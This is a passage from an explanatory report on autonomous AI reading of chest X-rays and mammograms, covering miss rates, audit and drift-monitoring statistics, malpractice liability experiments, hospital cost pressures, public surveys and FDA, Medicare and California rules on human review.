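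| Finnish primary care | ChestLink | 36.4% | 18% |
| Five NHS hospital sites | Annalise | 35% | 18.5% |

The Danish figures come from Radiology Today, the UK figures from AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, and the Finnish figures from Oxipit. The last row comes from *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026). Hospital patients often have abnormal X-rays, so even software that clears a third of the normal ones removes less than a fifth of the X-rays radiologists have to read.

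Storey and colleagues ran the AI silently for a year on 63,083 X-rays and found 31 clinically significant misses, which they report as 0.05 percent. But a miss could occur only among the 12,422 X-rays the AI cleared, so the rate per cleared X-ray is 0.25 percent, or one in 400. In the UK test of ChestLink, clinicians had reported abnormalities on 426 X-rays that the software called normal. Of these, 15 were clinically significant, or about 0.15 percent of the X-rays it cleared.

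A high sensitivity is also less reassuring when many patients are ill, because more of the X-rays that the AI clears will be abnormal. ChestLink's sensitivity in the Danish study was 99.1 percent, but 1,100 of the 1,529 X-rays were abnormal. According to the counts in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), it cleared 130 X-rays, and 10 of them, or one in 13, were abnormal. The Danish researchers found no major mistakes among the cleared X-rays, so the misses were presumably minor.

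Vasilev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of autonomous triage, in which AI cleared 15 to 99.8 percent of X-rays. In the study with the highest share, the AI missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only one large study ran in real-world conditions, on 575,549 preventive examinations in Moscow. Vasilev was also its first author. The AI cleared 54.8 percent of the examinations, with a sensitivity of 99.9 percent and a specificity of 100 percent.

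That perfect specificity is suspicious. It would mean that all 260,058 X-rays the AI passed to radiologists were abnormal, or 45 percent of a general population having check-ups, whereas the review gives the usual figure as 1 to 20 percent. Most likely, the calculation counted as abnormal every X-ray the AI didn't clear. The number of misses is more useful, at 290 among about 315,000 cleared X-rays, or 9 per 10,000.

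Vara's announcement doesn't give the share of mammograms that the approved version clears. In the PRAIM study, Vara's software tagged 56.7 percent of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study therefore tested a different use from the one now approved.

### Approved is not the same as used

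European approval allows a company to sell the software. National guidelines and hospitals then determine whether it is used. Vara itself says that screening programmes won't adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow". It also says that more than 60 percent of Germany's screening programme runs on its software, or more than 50 percent according to its press release. Both figures are for software used alongside radiologists.

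ChestLink has been on the market for more than four years, but there is little public information about its autonomous use. Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* describes its use at one site, a polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, for workplace health checks. Healthy patients can go home at once instead of waiting for a report, and the company says the software can report 26 percent of the polyclinic's X-ray studies. Workplace health checks are a favourable setting because most people having them are well.

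Unilabs, a large European diagnostics company, chose Oxipit's chest X-ray software for its whole network in February 2025, according to the law firm Sorainen, which advised on the deal. Oxipit also sells software that only assists radiologists, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Unilabs uses the autonomous mode. When Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit, it expected the purchase to have no material effect on its sales or profit that year, which suggests that Oxipit's business is small.

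In the United States, Sectra was still planning to seek FDA clearance for selected applications in November 2026. Nash and colleagues say autonomous reporting isn't legal in Britain because radiation rules require a human to sign the report.

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a pilot that began at a clinic in Singapore in January 2025. Family doctors there can act immediately on X-rays that the AI calls normal. A radiologist still reports every X-ray, and does so by the following day for those the AI called normal. Patients get most of the speed benefit of AI-only reporting, and the clinic learns of any misses within a day, but radiologists have just as many X-rays to read.

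### What happens when nobody reads the cleared scans

Checking an AI takes little extra work while radiologists still report everything. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its findings with the radiologists' reports on 25,104 X-rays and found 5,289 disagreements. One outside radiologist reviewed all of them in under five hours and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings missing from the reports. The same kind of comparison can also find the AI's misses, and both Storey's silent trial and ChestLink's shadow stage rely on it.

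Once the software clears scans alone, there is no second report to compare with. The hospital then learns of a miss only if the patient gets worse and someone looks back at the old scan. Nash and colleagues think incident reports from staff won't be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans the AI has cleared.

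For breast screening, that sample would have to be very large. Suppose 100,000 women include 600 with a cancer that is visible on the mammogram, and the AI clears 60,000 women, 12 of whom have one of these cancers. The AI has passed 98 percent of the cancers to radiologists and missed 2 per 10,000 women cleared. Eisemann and colleagues found a similar rate in PRAIM, where radiologists detected 45 cancers among 262,055 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, or 1.7 per 10,000.

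The programme wants to show that the miss rate is below 4 per 10,000. If an audit of n scans finds no cancers, the programme can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it has to re-read 7,500 cleared scans and find no cancers. But at the true rate of 2 per 10,000, those scans would contain 1.5 cancers on average, and the chance of finding none is about 22 percent. Although the AI's miss rate is half the limit, the audit would fail to show that it is below the limit about four times out of five.

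A larger audit can find a few cancers and still show that the rate is below the limit. But to have an 80 percent chance of showing this, it would need to cover roughly 48,000 of the 60,000 cleared scans, which would cancel most of the saving from not reading them.

Re-reading is also imperfect because radiologists miss cancers too. If the auditors catch only 70 percent of the cancers, finding none in 7,500 scans shows only that the rate is below 5.7 per 10,000. They would also have to recall women to find out whether suspicious scans show cancer. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in PRAIM recalled 3,067 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged normal to find those 45 cancers. At those rates, an audit of 7,500 scans would lead to about 88 recalls for one or two cancers.

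The alternative is to wait for interval cancers, but these are hard to interpret because radiologists also miss cancers and some tumours only become visible after the screening. In the Norwegian data, the 70 percent of mammograms with the lowest AI scores included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, or about 9 per 10,000 mammograms. Two radiologists had read those mammograms and hadn't found the cancers. At the same rate, the 60,000 cleared women in the example would have about 53 interval cancers even if radiologists had read every scan. The AI's 12 extra misses would be spread over the next two or three years, some would turn up only at the next screening, and the total would be well within the range that chance could produce.

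### Noticing that the AI has changed

Even a successful audit shows only how the AI performed at the time. Vara warns that accuracy can drift when the AI is used with new mammography machines or at new sites, or when the group of women screened changes, as is happening now that European programmes are widening their age limits. The company says it obtained approval because of ATMON, a monitoring system it built around the AI.

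ATMON sets the threshold for each site, then tracks changes in mammography hardware, the health of the computer system, daily performance signals, and rates of cancer detection and recall. If any signal moves outside its limits, ATMON stops autonomous reporting at that site and radiologists go back to reading every mammogram. The announcement doesn't give the limits, so outsiders can't judge how far a signal would have to move before that happened.

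Cancer detection is the most important signal to monitor, but it is also the slowest to reveal a problem. PRAIM's sites each screened about 1,900 women a month and found about 11 cancers. If the AI at one site began to clear 10 percent of the cancers instead of 2 percent, the site would find about 10 a month instead of 11. Chance alone typically moves that number up or down by three, so it could take years to notice this fivefold increase in misses from cancer detection alone.

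The AI's own scores change much sooner, and a change can be detected without waiting for diagnoses. If a site that usually clears 57 percent of mammograms suddenly clears 70 percent, something has probably changed in the images or in the women attending. Such a shift occurred in the silent run in London, where the AI would have recalled far too many women. However, scores can shift without the AI becoming less accurate, and the AI can get worse at spotting one type of tumour with hardly any change in its scores.

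Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, tested this approach in a simulation with several hospitals. A separate program for each site compared every new batch of the AI's outputs with a reference set, and this detected drift better than one central monitor that pooled all the sites. When sites had no reference data of their own, the best version had an F1 score of 74.3 percent. F1 combines the share of real drifts that the monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are real. If the two shares were equal, the monitor would miss about one drift in four, and about one in four of its alarms would be false. Missing a drift is the more serious error because it could leave a faulty AI clearing scans for months, while a false alarm leads to some extra reading.

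*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, to an AI that reads mammograms. CUSUM adds up small deviations from expected performance until the total crosses a limit, so it can catch a slow decline that no single month's figures would show. Tracking accuracy this way requires confirmed diagnoses, which arrive late or never for cleared scans.

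Pooling audits across sites would make them much cheaper. Vara says its software handles 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If it cleared 57 percent of them, an audit of 48,000 scans would cover about a third of one month's cleared mammograms, and the companies and programmes could spread the work over a year. But the result would be an average over all sites, so one clinic with a badly adjusted new scanner could miss many cancers without changing the average much. A programme would need pooled audits to measure the miss rate, and would also need to monitor the AI's scores at each site to decide when radiologists should go back to reading every scan.

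## Mock juries, surveys and executives' statements: the pressures against human review

A hospital deciding whether radiologists should keep reviewing an AI's readings will consider more than accuracy. Review could come to seem unnecessary because radiologists nearly always agree with the software, or obstructive because each override takes time, adds expense or exposes someone to a lawsuit. Researchers have measured some of these pressures, but others are guesses about how hospitals and radiologists will behave.

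### Paying someone to agree

In the embolism records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the AI and the radiologists agreed on 96.7 percent of scans, and radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings over time. A hospital administrator could reasonably ask what the radiologist's review added.

But only about 10 percent of the scans showed a clot, and two readers who each flagged a random 10 percent of scans would agree on 82 percent of them. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* shows how little overall agreement can reveal about the positive scans. Two radiologists and three AI programs all called 3,517 of 3,902 emergency head scans (90 percent) negative. Experts reviewed the other 385 and confirmed bleeding in 176. The first radiologist had missed 24 of these bleeds that at least one program flagged, and the second radiologist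 had also missed eight of the 24.

The value of review depends on how often the radiologist is right when the radiologist and the AI disagree. At 96.7 percent agreement, 10,000 scans produce 330 disagreements. If the radiologist is right in 60 percent of them, review fixes 198 errors and introduces 132, leaving 66 fewer errors. At the $10 per reading that Agarwal and colleagues assumed for chest X-rays, review costs about $1,500 per error avoided. That is cheap for a missed cancer but expensive for a trivial error. If the radiologist is right only 45 percent of the time, review adds 33 errors overall.

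The administrator is right that the maximum benefit of review shrinks as agreement rises, while its cost stays the same. But the hospital can't pay for only the 330 useful readings, because nobody knows which scans they are until a radiologist has read them. To identify them in advance, it would need an AI whose uncertainty predicts its errors, which is also what a good division of cases requires.

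### Mock jurors and the ignored flag

Legal risk is the best measured of these pressures. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment.

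The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. The others varied whether the AI had flagged the abnormality, and some also gave the AI's error rate. For the brain bleed, participants sided with the patient as follows.

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56% |
| It also found no bleed | 50% |
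| It also found no bleed, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent of mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when it had agreed with the radiologist. Radiologists were therefore clearly worse off when they had dismissed an AI flag. The apparent benefit of having the AI agree, 50 against 56 percent, is small enough to be due to chance.

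Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. Bernstein argues that people think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. That explanation fits a radiologist who dismissed an AI flag, but it fits the drop from 50 to 33 percent less well, because in that case the radiologist and the AI had agreed. Perhaps participants who learned that the AI's negative results are rarely wrong concluded that this bleed must have been hard to see.

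If a patient sues because a radiologist dismissed an AI flag, the useful figure is the share of the AI's flags that are false. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm screening study, the AI flagged 3,162 women, and the hospital found cancer in 246 of them. A defence lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that about 92 percent of the flags hadn't led to a cancer diagnosis. Citing the false-flag rate might hurt the defence if the software's flags were usually right.

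The mock jurors responded individually to short written cases, without hearing from opposing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Bettelheim reports few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology. The size of the effect in a courtroom is therefore unknown, though its direction seems plausible.

The cases also all involved a patient who was harmed. Radiologists never face a jury for correctly dismissing false alarms, but one mistaken dismissal may end a career. A radiologist worried about lawsuits is therefore safer ordering another test when a flag is doubtful. Bernstein calls this defensive medicine and warns that it can raise costs and make patients anxious.

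### Does the risk change what radiologists do?

Fear of lawsuits is common. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52 percent named it as a source of stress, the third most common source. The paper also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could find them years later.

There is much less evidence that this fear changes how radiologists respond to AI. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this effect in their chest X-ray experiment, but the data didn't fit it, though nobody could sue over those readings. Radiologists in European screening still reject many AI flags. In PRAIM, they often kept to their original judgement after a safety-net alert, and arbitrators in the NHS evaluation overruled 2,400 of the AI's recalls. But European doctors face different malpractice systems,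 so American radiologists may be more cautious.

If fear of lawsuits does make radiologists defer more to AI, it could also distort the evidence on whether their review is worthwhile. Radiologists would accept more of the AI's flags, so agreement would rise without the AI improving, and an administrator looking at the agreement rate would see a stronger case for dropping review. No study has tested that whole sequence.

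The jury results also don't show that using AI raises a radiologist's total legal risk. The "AI penalty" applies only to misses, and AI can prevent some of them. If a radiologist working without AI misses 20 bleeds, every patient sues, and jurors decide as they did in the experiment, the radiologist loses about 11 cases. If the radiologist misses only 12 with AI, eight of which the AI had flagged, the radiologist loses about eight cases, six of them over flagged bleeds and two over the others. Even if the AI had flagged every remaining miss, the radiologist would lose fewer cases than without AI as long as misses fell by more than about 23 percent.

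Reader studies give mixed answers on whether radiologists miss fewer cases when they use AI. In the results that Zhao and colleagues pooled, AI cut the share of cancers that clinicians missed from 33 to 21 percent. But in the study of children's X-rays by Lee and colleagues, readers using AI missed slightly more cases of intussusception than unaided readers, and the AI had flagged many of the cases they missed. Missing a case that the AI flagged is the worst outcome for a radiologist, legally as well as medically. The calculation also assumes that patients are equally likely to sue whether or not there is a flag on file, but a flag probably makes them more likely to sue.

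Bettelheim reports that Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk and improve jurors' view of whether they met their duty of care. This gives radiologists a reason to review more thoroughly, though Bettelheim asks whether doctors can find the time.

### Who gets the blame when nobody reviews

The mock jurors judged a radiologist who had made a decision. If the AI reports a scan by itself, no radiologist has made one, and the patient would presumably sue the hospital or the software company. This gives both a reason to keep a radiologist in the process, even one who adds little accuracy.

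Johns Hopkins researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (Bettelheim, 2026). They attributed this to a belief that the human operator controls the technology. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case over a death that followed the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A developer whose product works without a doctor can't use that defence.

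The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move some of this liability off doctors. In November 2026, it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. The same policy would protect doctors who decline to follow an AI's recommendation or choose not to use the tool, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

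The AMA's reasons partly apply to radiology. It worries that an AI may make a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician can't always check it. A radiologist can usually check a mark on a scan, but may not always be able to check a report that an AI drafted from the patient's whole file.

The AMA's proposal would protect doctors who reject the AI's advice as well as those who follow it, so at least on paper it would remove much of the penalty that Bernstein and colleagues measured. Protecting only doctors who followed the AI would make overriding it relatively more dangerous. The proposal would also make a radiologist's signature less useful to a hospital as legal cover. Hospitals might then have less reason to pay for review that adds no accuracy, though whether they would cut back is a guess.

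Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that an earlier AMA framework, from October, divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also criticizes indemnification clauses, the contract terms that settle who pays when a patient sues.

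### A hospital chief's proposal

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, made the best-known call to drop some human review. On March 25, 2026, he told a forum that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business reported the remark in *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, adding that radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging rises.

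Katz described something narrower than the quotation suggests. The AI would read mammograms first, and radiologists would check the ones it called abnormal. ScreenTrustCAD offers some support for this kind of autonomous triage. Its AI-only arrangement, in which two radiologists decided on every woman the AI flagged, found almost as many cancers as double reading. But European programmes would be removing one or two of their readers, while an American hospital normally has a single radiologist read each mammogram and would be removing the only one.

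Two other hospital chiefs on the panel were enthusiastic. Sandra Scott of One Brooklyn Health, which has tight margins, called the idea a game-changer. David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that the AI his hospitals use is "actually better than human beings", though Semafor attributes that phrase to Katz. Lubarsky added that for women not considered high-risk, a negative result is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

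That figure is similar to PRAIM's, where radiologists found 1.7 cancers per 10,000 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. But it probably leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. In MASAI, about 15 women per 10,000 in the AI-supported group had an interval cancer, even though a radiologist had looked at every mammogram. Swedish women wait longer between screenings than many Americans do, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

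Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only readings would immediately lead to patient harm and death. Given the Stockholm results, this claim goes beyond the evidence for mammography triage, but it is more defensible for reading in general, since no trial has shown that AI alone is safe across everything a radiologist reads. The Doctors Council (2026), a union that represents doctors in Katz's system, said it was "deeply disappointed" and welcomed technology that strengthens physicians' judgement without replacing it.

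The most useful reply was about money and came from Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, which Katz used to lead. At the American Roentgen Ray Society's meeting in April, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he said that radiology labour makes up less than 1 percent of the department's $9.2 billion annual budget, and that the department expects a structural deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Its revenue is largely fixed, so AI can help only by cutting costs.

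One percent of the budget is $92 million, so replacing every radiologist with free software would close less than 8 percent of the gap. The county would realistically save less, because radiologists spend only about a third of their day reading images and someone would still have to do the rest of the job. If a third of the labour cost went on reading, the county could save at most about $30 million, before paying for the software or any audits.

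Brunner is right that this wouldn't rescue the health system, but that doesn't mean a hospital would turn down $30 million. His figure also comes from a county with a fixed income, and a hospital that earns a fee for each scan has more to gain from faster reading. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools become widely used, and that the shortage of radiologists is leading hospitals to buy AI to add capacity, not to replace readers. MedScout sells market data to medical companies, and its report describes purchases, which are better evidence of what hospitals want than remarks at a panel.

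### The queue for a reading

Delays put more pressure on hospitals than salaries do. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body linked to the American College of Radiology, studied 2.9 million outpatient scans of Medicare patients. The time between scan and interpretation rose by 60 percent from 2022 to 2023 and by another 27 percent from 2023 to 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). It rose by 177 percent over the decade to 2024, and 92 percent of that increase came in the last three years.

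In Pittsburgh, some patients wait four to six weeks for a report. CBS News' *Why patients are waiting anxiously as medical imaging results take weeks* includes an interview with Jerome Scherer, a doctor with Crohn's disease who waited five weeks for his results. By then, a flare-up had torn a hole in his bowel. He believes an earlier reading would have kept him out of hospital.

Patients like Scherer wait five weeks for a radiologist's reading, so they could be better off with an AI's reading today even if the AI is somewhat less accurate. But a hospital could let doctors act on the AI's reading at once and still keep human review, as the Singapore clinic does. A review five weeks later would protect patients less than a prompt one, though it would still catch some of the AI's misses.

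Whether queues keep growing depends on demand, the number of radiologists and how fast they work. One Pittsburgh hospital group says demand for advanced imaging is rising by 3 to 4 percent a year, close to the national growth in caseloads since 2018. The number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare grew by about 1.8 percent a year between 2014 and 2023. So output per radiologist has to rise by 1 to 2 percent a year to stop queues from growing.

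Some radiologists have already done far more than that. Hyland (2026), a software company that sells imaging systems, cites an analysis of 46.4 million examinations in which the most productive 25 percent of radiologists read 30.6 percent more examinations per day than in 2018 and worked 19.7 percent more shifts per quarter, or about 56 percent more examinations per quarter. If they keep speeding up, the review that hospitals are paying for could become cursory, but that is conjecture because the figures don't include accuracy.

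AI might ease the pressure without removing any radiologists. Rad AI says its software, which drafts parts of reports, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). That would let a radiologist do 12.5 percent more work in the same time. With demand growing by 3.5 percent a year and the workforce by 1.8 percent, the gain would cover the difference for about seven years. The 27 percent gain in CT efficiency that Mosaic claims would cover it for about 14 years. Both companies are describing their own products, and independent studies have found much smaller gains or none. Curtis Langlotz, the Stanford radiologist, says that sorting true detections from false ones can even slow radiologists down.

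The same arithmetic suggests that AI working alone on some scans wouldn't soon put radiologists out of work. In the tests of autonomous triage, software cleared between 8 and 18.5 percent of all chest X-rays. Even if a hospital could cut its entire workload by 10 percent this way, growth in demand would cancel the reduction in about six years.

Longer-term forecasts are less consistent. Hyland cites projections that demand will rise by about 17 percent for MRI and 25 percent for CT by 2055, less than 1 percent a year. The projected 47,119 radiologists in 2055 would be about 31 percent more than in 2023, so on those figures supply would outgrow demand. Yet Hyland also cites a projection that the workforce will meet only 90 percent of need by 2038. The forecasts probably assume different numbers of scans ordered per patient. That number is hard to predict, and faster, cheaper AI readings might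 well increase it.

### What patients and doctors say they want

Most older Americans say they don't want AI reading their scans without a doctor. The Radiology Business Management Association (RBMA), a trade body, commissioned a survey of 1,007 people aged 65 and over in November 2026. In RBMA's *New Survey* (2026), 84 percent wanted only a trained doctor or radiologist to review their images, and 6 percent were comfortable with AI reviewing them without full physician oversight.

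RBMA has an obvious interest in that answer, and its announcement presents the result alongside a campaign against cuts in payments to doctors. Still, the margin of error is 3 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the gap. A more serious weakness is that none of the published results involve a trade-off. In the same survey, 35 percent said they had faced delays scheduling a healthcare appointment in the past year, and 59 percent of those waited more than four weeks. Some of the 84 percent might choose differently if the alternative to an AI's reading were another month of waiting.

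Polling described in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) found that adults in general are also more open to AI in health care if a human does the final review. KFF is a health policy research organisation with no stake in radiologists' pay, so this is better evidence of which way public opinion leans. But the polling covers health care broadly, and people may feel differently about AI reading a mammogram than about a chatbot giving a diagnosis.

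Doctors disagree about who should answer for an AI's mistakes. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Radiologist burnout* argues that letting AI interpret images alone could also cause "moral injury", because radiologists would know that the system makes mistakes but could no longer control them. This effect is plausible but has not been measured.

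Doctors' organisations have a professional interest in human review, which makes their statements harder to weigh. Radiologists would lose work if hospitals dropped review, just as hospital chiefs would save money. In June 2026, the AMA adopted policies to keep AI under physician oversight, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

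The AMA has since taken a less absolute position. Under its October framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and oversight can change as the evidence does, as Kallur describes in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. In principle, this would allow an AI to report some scans alone if it had proved accurate on them. But the framework isn't binding, and its questions about evidence and risk are too general to establish how low a miss rate would have to be before a hospital could stop having radiologists read normal mammograms.

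## What laws and professional rules require of the radiologist

A hospital can't let software report scans just because it trusts the software. Regulators decide which uses a company may sell software for, legislatures decide who may practise medicine, and insurers decide whose work they will pay for. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Place | May an AI report a scan with no radiologist judging it? | Main reason |
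|---|---|---|
| United States (federal rules) | Not as a cleared use of the usual types of radiology AI | The FDA clears these as aids to a clinician who reads the scan |
| California | No | Only a licensed person may diagnose |
| Utah | Only if the state agrees to suspend its rules for a trial | Licensing law |
| European Union | Yes for a few certified products, where national rules allow it | Each country has its own radiation and screening rules |
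| Britain | No | Radiation rules require a human to sign the report |

### Clearance for a stated use

The FDA regulates products and largely leaves the practice of medicine to the states. A company must declare its software's intended use (what it does, on which images and for whom), and the FDA judges the evidence only for that use. Most radiology AI takes the 510(k) route, where a new product counts as equivalent to an existing one only if it has the same intended use. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes four types of radiology AI.

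| Type | What the software does | What the radiologist still does |
|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Alerts a clinician to an urgent scan | Reads every scan, with or without an alert |
| Detection | Marks suspicious places on the image | Reads the whole image and judges each mark |
| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious spot that the radiologist has picked out | Makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds suspicious spots and scores them | Makes the diagnosis |

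All four types assume that a clinician reads the scan. The federal regulation on triage software specifies that the software does not remove cases from the reading queue. Autonomous triage would therefore be a new intended use, and a company selling software for it couldn't claim equivalence to any of these products. The company would probably need the FDA to create a new device type through the De Novo route, as the FDA did for IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease.

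Doctors have more freedom than companies because they may use a cleared product off-label, for a purpose the FDA hasn't reviewed. A hospital that stopped reading the scans its triage tool hadn't flagged would probably conflict with state licensing law before it broke any FDA rule.

Federal rules under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 allow only physicians with specified training to interpret mammograms, and require each report to include the interpreting physician's name. Mitchell Katz's plan for New York, in which radiologists would see only the mammograms that AI flagged as abnormal, would conflict with these rules even if the FDA authorized the software.

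### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let companies that already had a clearance for one type of radiology AI release further products of that type without a new 510(k) premarket review. In exchange, the companies would have trained users, published more information and monitored the products after release. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, and the FDA denied it on April 1, 2026.

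Carey describes why the FDA denied the exemption request. Getting one product cleared doesn't show that a company will test the next one properly. When the FDA looked at several years of cleared products under one product code, it found that it had put every application on hold, each partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those companies already had an authorization. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would readily notice if a product became less accurate. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a correct AI flag from a false one without a biopsy. The agency was also concerned about the limits of monitoring products after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

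Harrison.ai drew the opposite conclusion from the same record, arguing in its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA should reconsider its requirements. It says AI assists with only about 1 percent of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, far less than in Europe or Australia. It also supports a suggestion that the FDA accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of expensive reader studies, because clinicians routinely verify AI's recommendations.

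That last argument is weak for software that assists radiologists. In the chest X-ray and prostate experiments, assisted readers did worse than the AI alone, so the AI's own accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of the readings patients would get. The argument would be good for a product meant to work alone, because the software's own accuracy matters most there. But even if the FDA had granted the petition, the exempted products would still have been aids to a clinician.

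### Software that drafts the whole report

Three developers of report-drafting models received breakthrough designations from the FDA in 2026. A designation gives a developer more regular contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell the model. Cognita received its designation in March, and Aidoc's, announced in June, covers four life-threatening findings (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Harrison.ai announced its own in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

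Practices already use such models in research studies that an ethics board has approved. That is presumably how Mosaic's models drafted nearly 8 million reports without FDA authorization.

The FDA hasn't settled how to test AI tools that draft radiology reports. A typical detection tool looks for one finding, but a draft report could contain any of thousands, and Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, told Palmer that testing them all would be infeasible. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with comments due by October 19. FDA (2026) suggests testing these products somewhat the way doctors are tested. A developer would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then show that the product works in real or realistic clinical conditions.

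The paper also ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A drafting model could therefore face moderate requirements when a radiologist checks every draft and much heavier ones, perhaps including a randomised trial, if its drafts went out without review. The paper does not bind the FDA, but it does treat autonomous software as something to evaluate.

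### Who gets paid for a reading

Medicare pays separately for making an image and for interpreting it, and a physician must provide the interpretation. A practice that let AI report a scan alone would save the radiologist's time but lose the interpretation fee. That removes much of the financial reason to do it, except in health systems whose income doesn't depend on the number of scans they read.

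New billing codes for AI often still require a physician's involvement. The code for software that measures plaque in heart arteries on a CT scan requires "interpretation and report by a physician or other qualified health care professional", as quoted in AAPC's *Identify CCTA Code With AI Analysis in 2026 MPFS Proposed Rule*. However, Medicare already pays for a fully automated check of retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

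The AMA, which maintains the codes, has proposed a broader change, a framework for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses" that would let hospitals bill for software that interprets data, including diagnostic images, without a physician doing the underlying analysis. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* points out that these codes would be separate from FDA authorization, so a hospital could have a code for a product it may not lawfully use. The codes would start as temporary and lapse if evidence for the service doesn't accumulate.

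Medicare's proposed outpatient payment rule for 2027 includes a separate category for clinical AI software. The Becker's article *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* lists examples such as scoring fracture risk from CT and comparing brain MRIs quantitatively. These mostly supplement a radiologist's report with measurements, so paying for them wouldn't mean paying for AI to read scans without a radiologist.

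### California: judgement as an ability

States decide who may practise medicine, and 22 of them passed 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that state law already allowed only a licensed natural person to practise medicine, and that an AI may not diagnose or treat a patient. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 on September 30, 2026, adding rules for hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from January 1, 2027. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement when AI output informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in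 performing one.

Deciding that a mammogram shows no cancer is a diagnosis in any ordinary sense, so the ban on independent AI should cover autonomous triage as well as AI alone. AI-assisted reading remains lawful.

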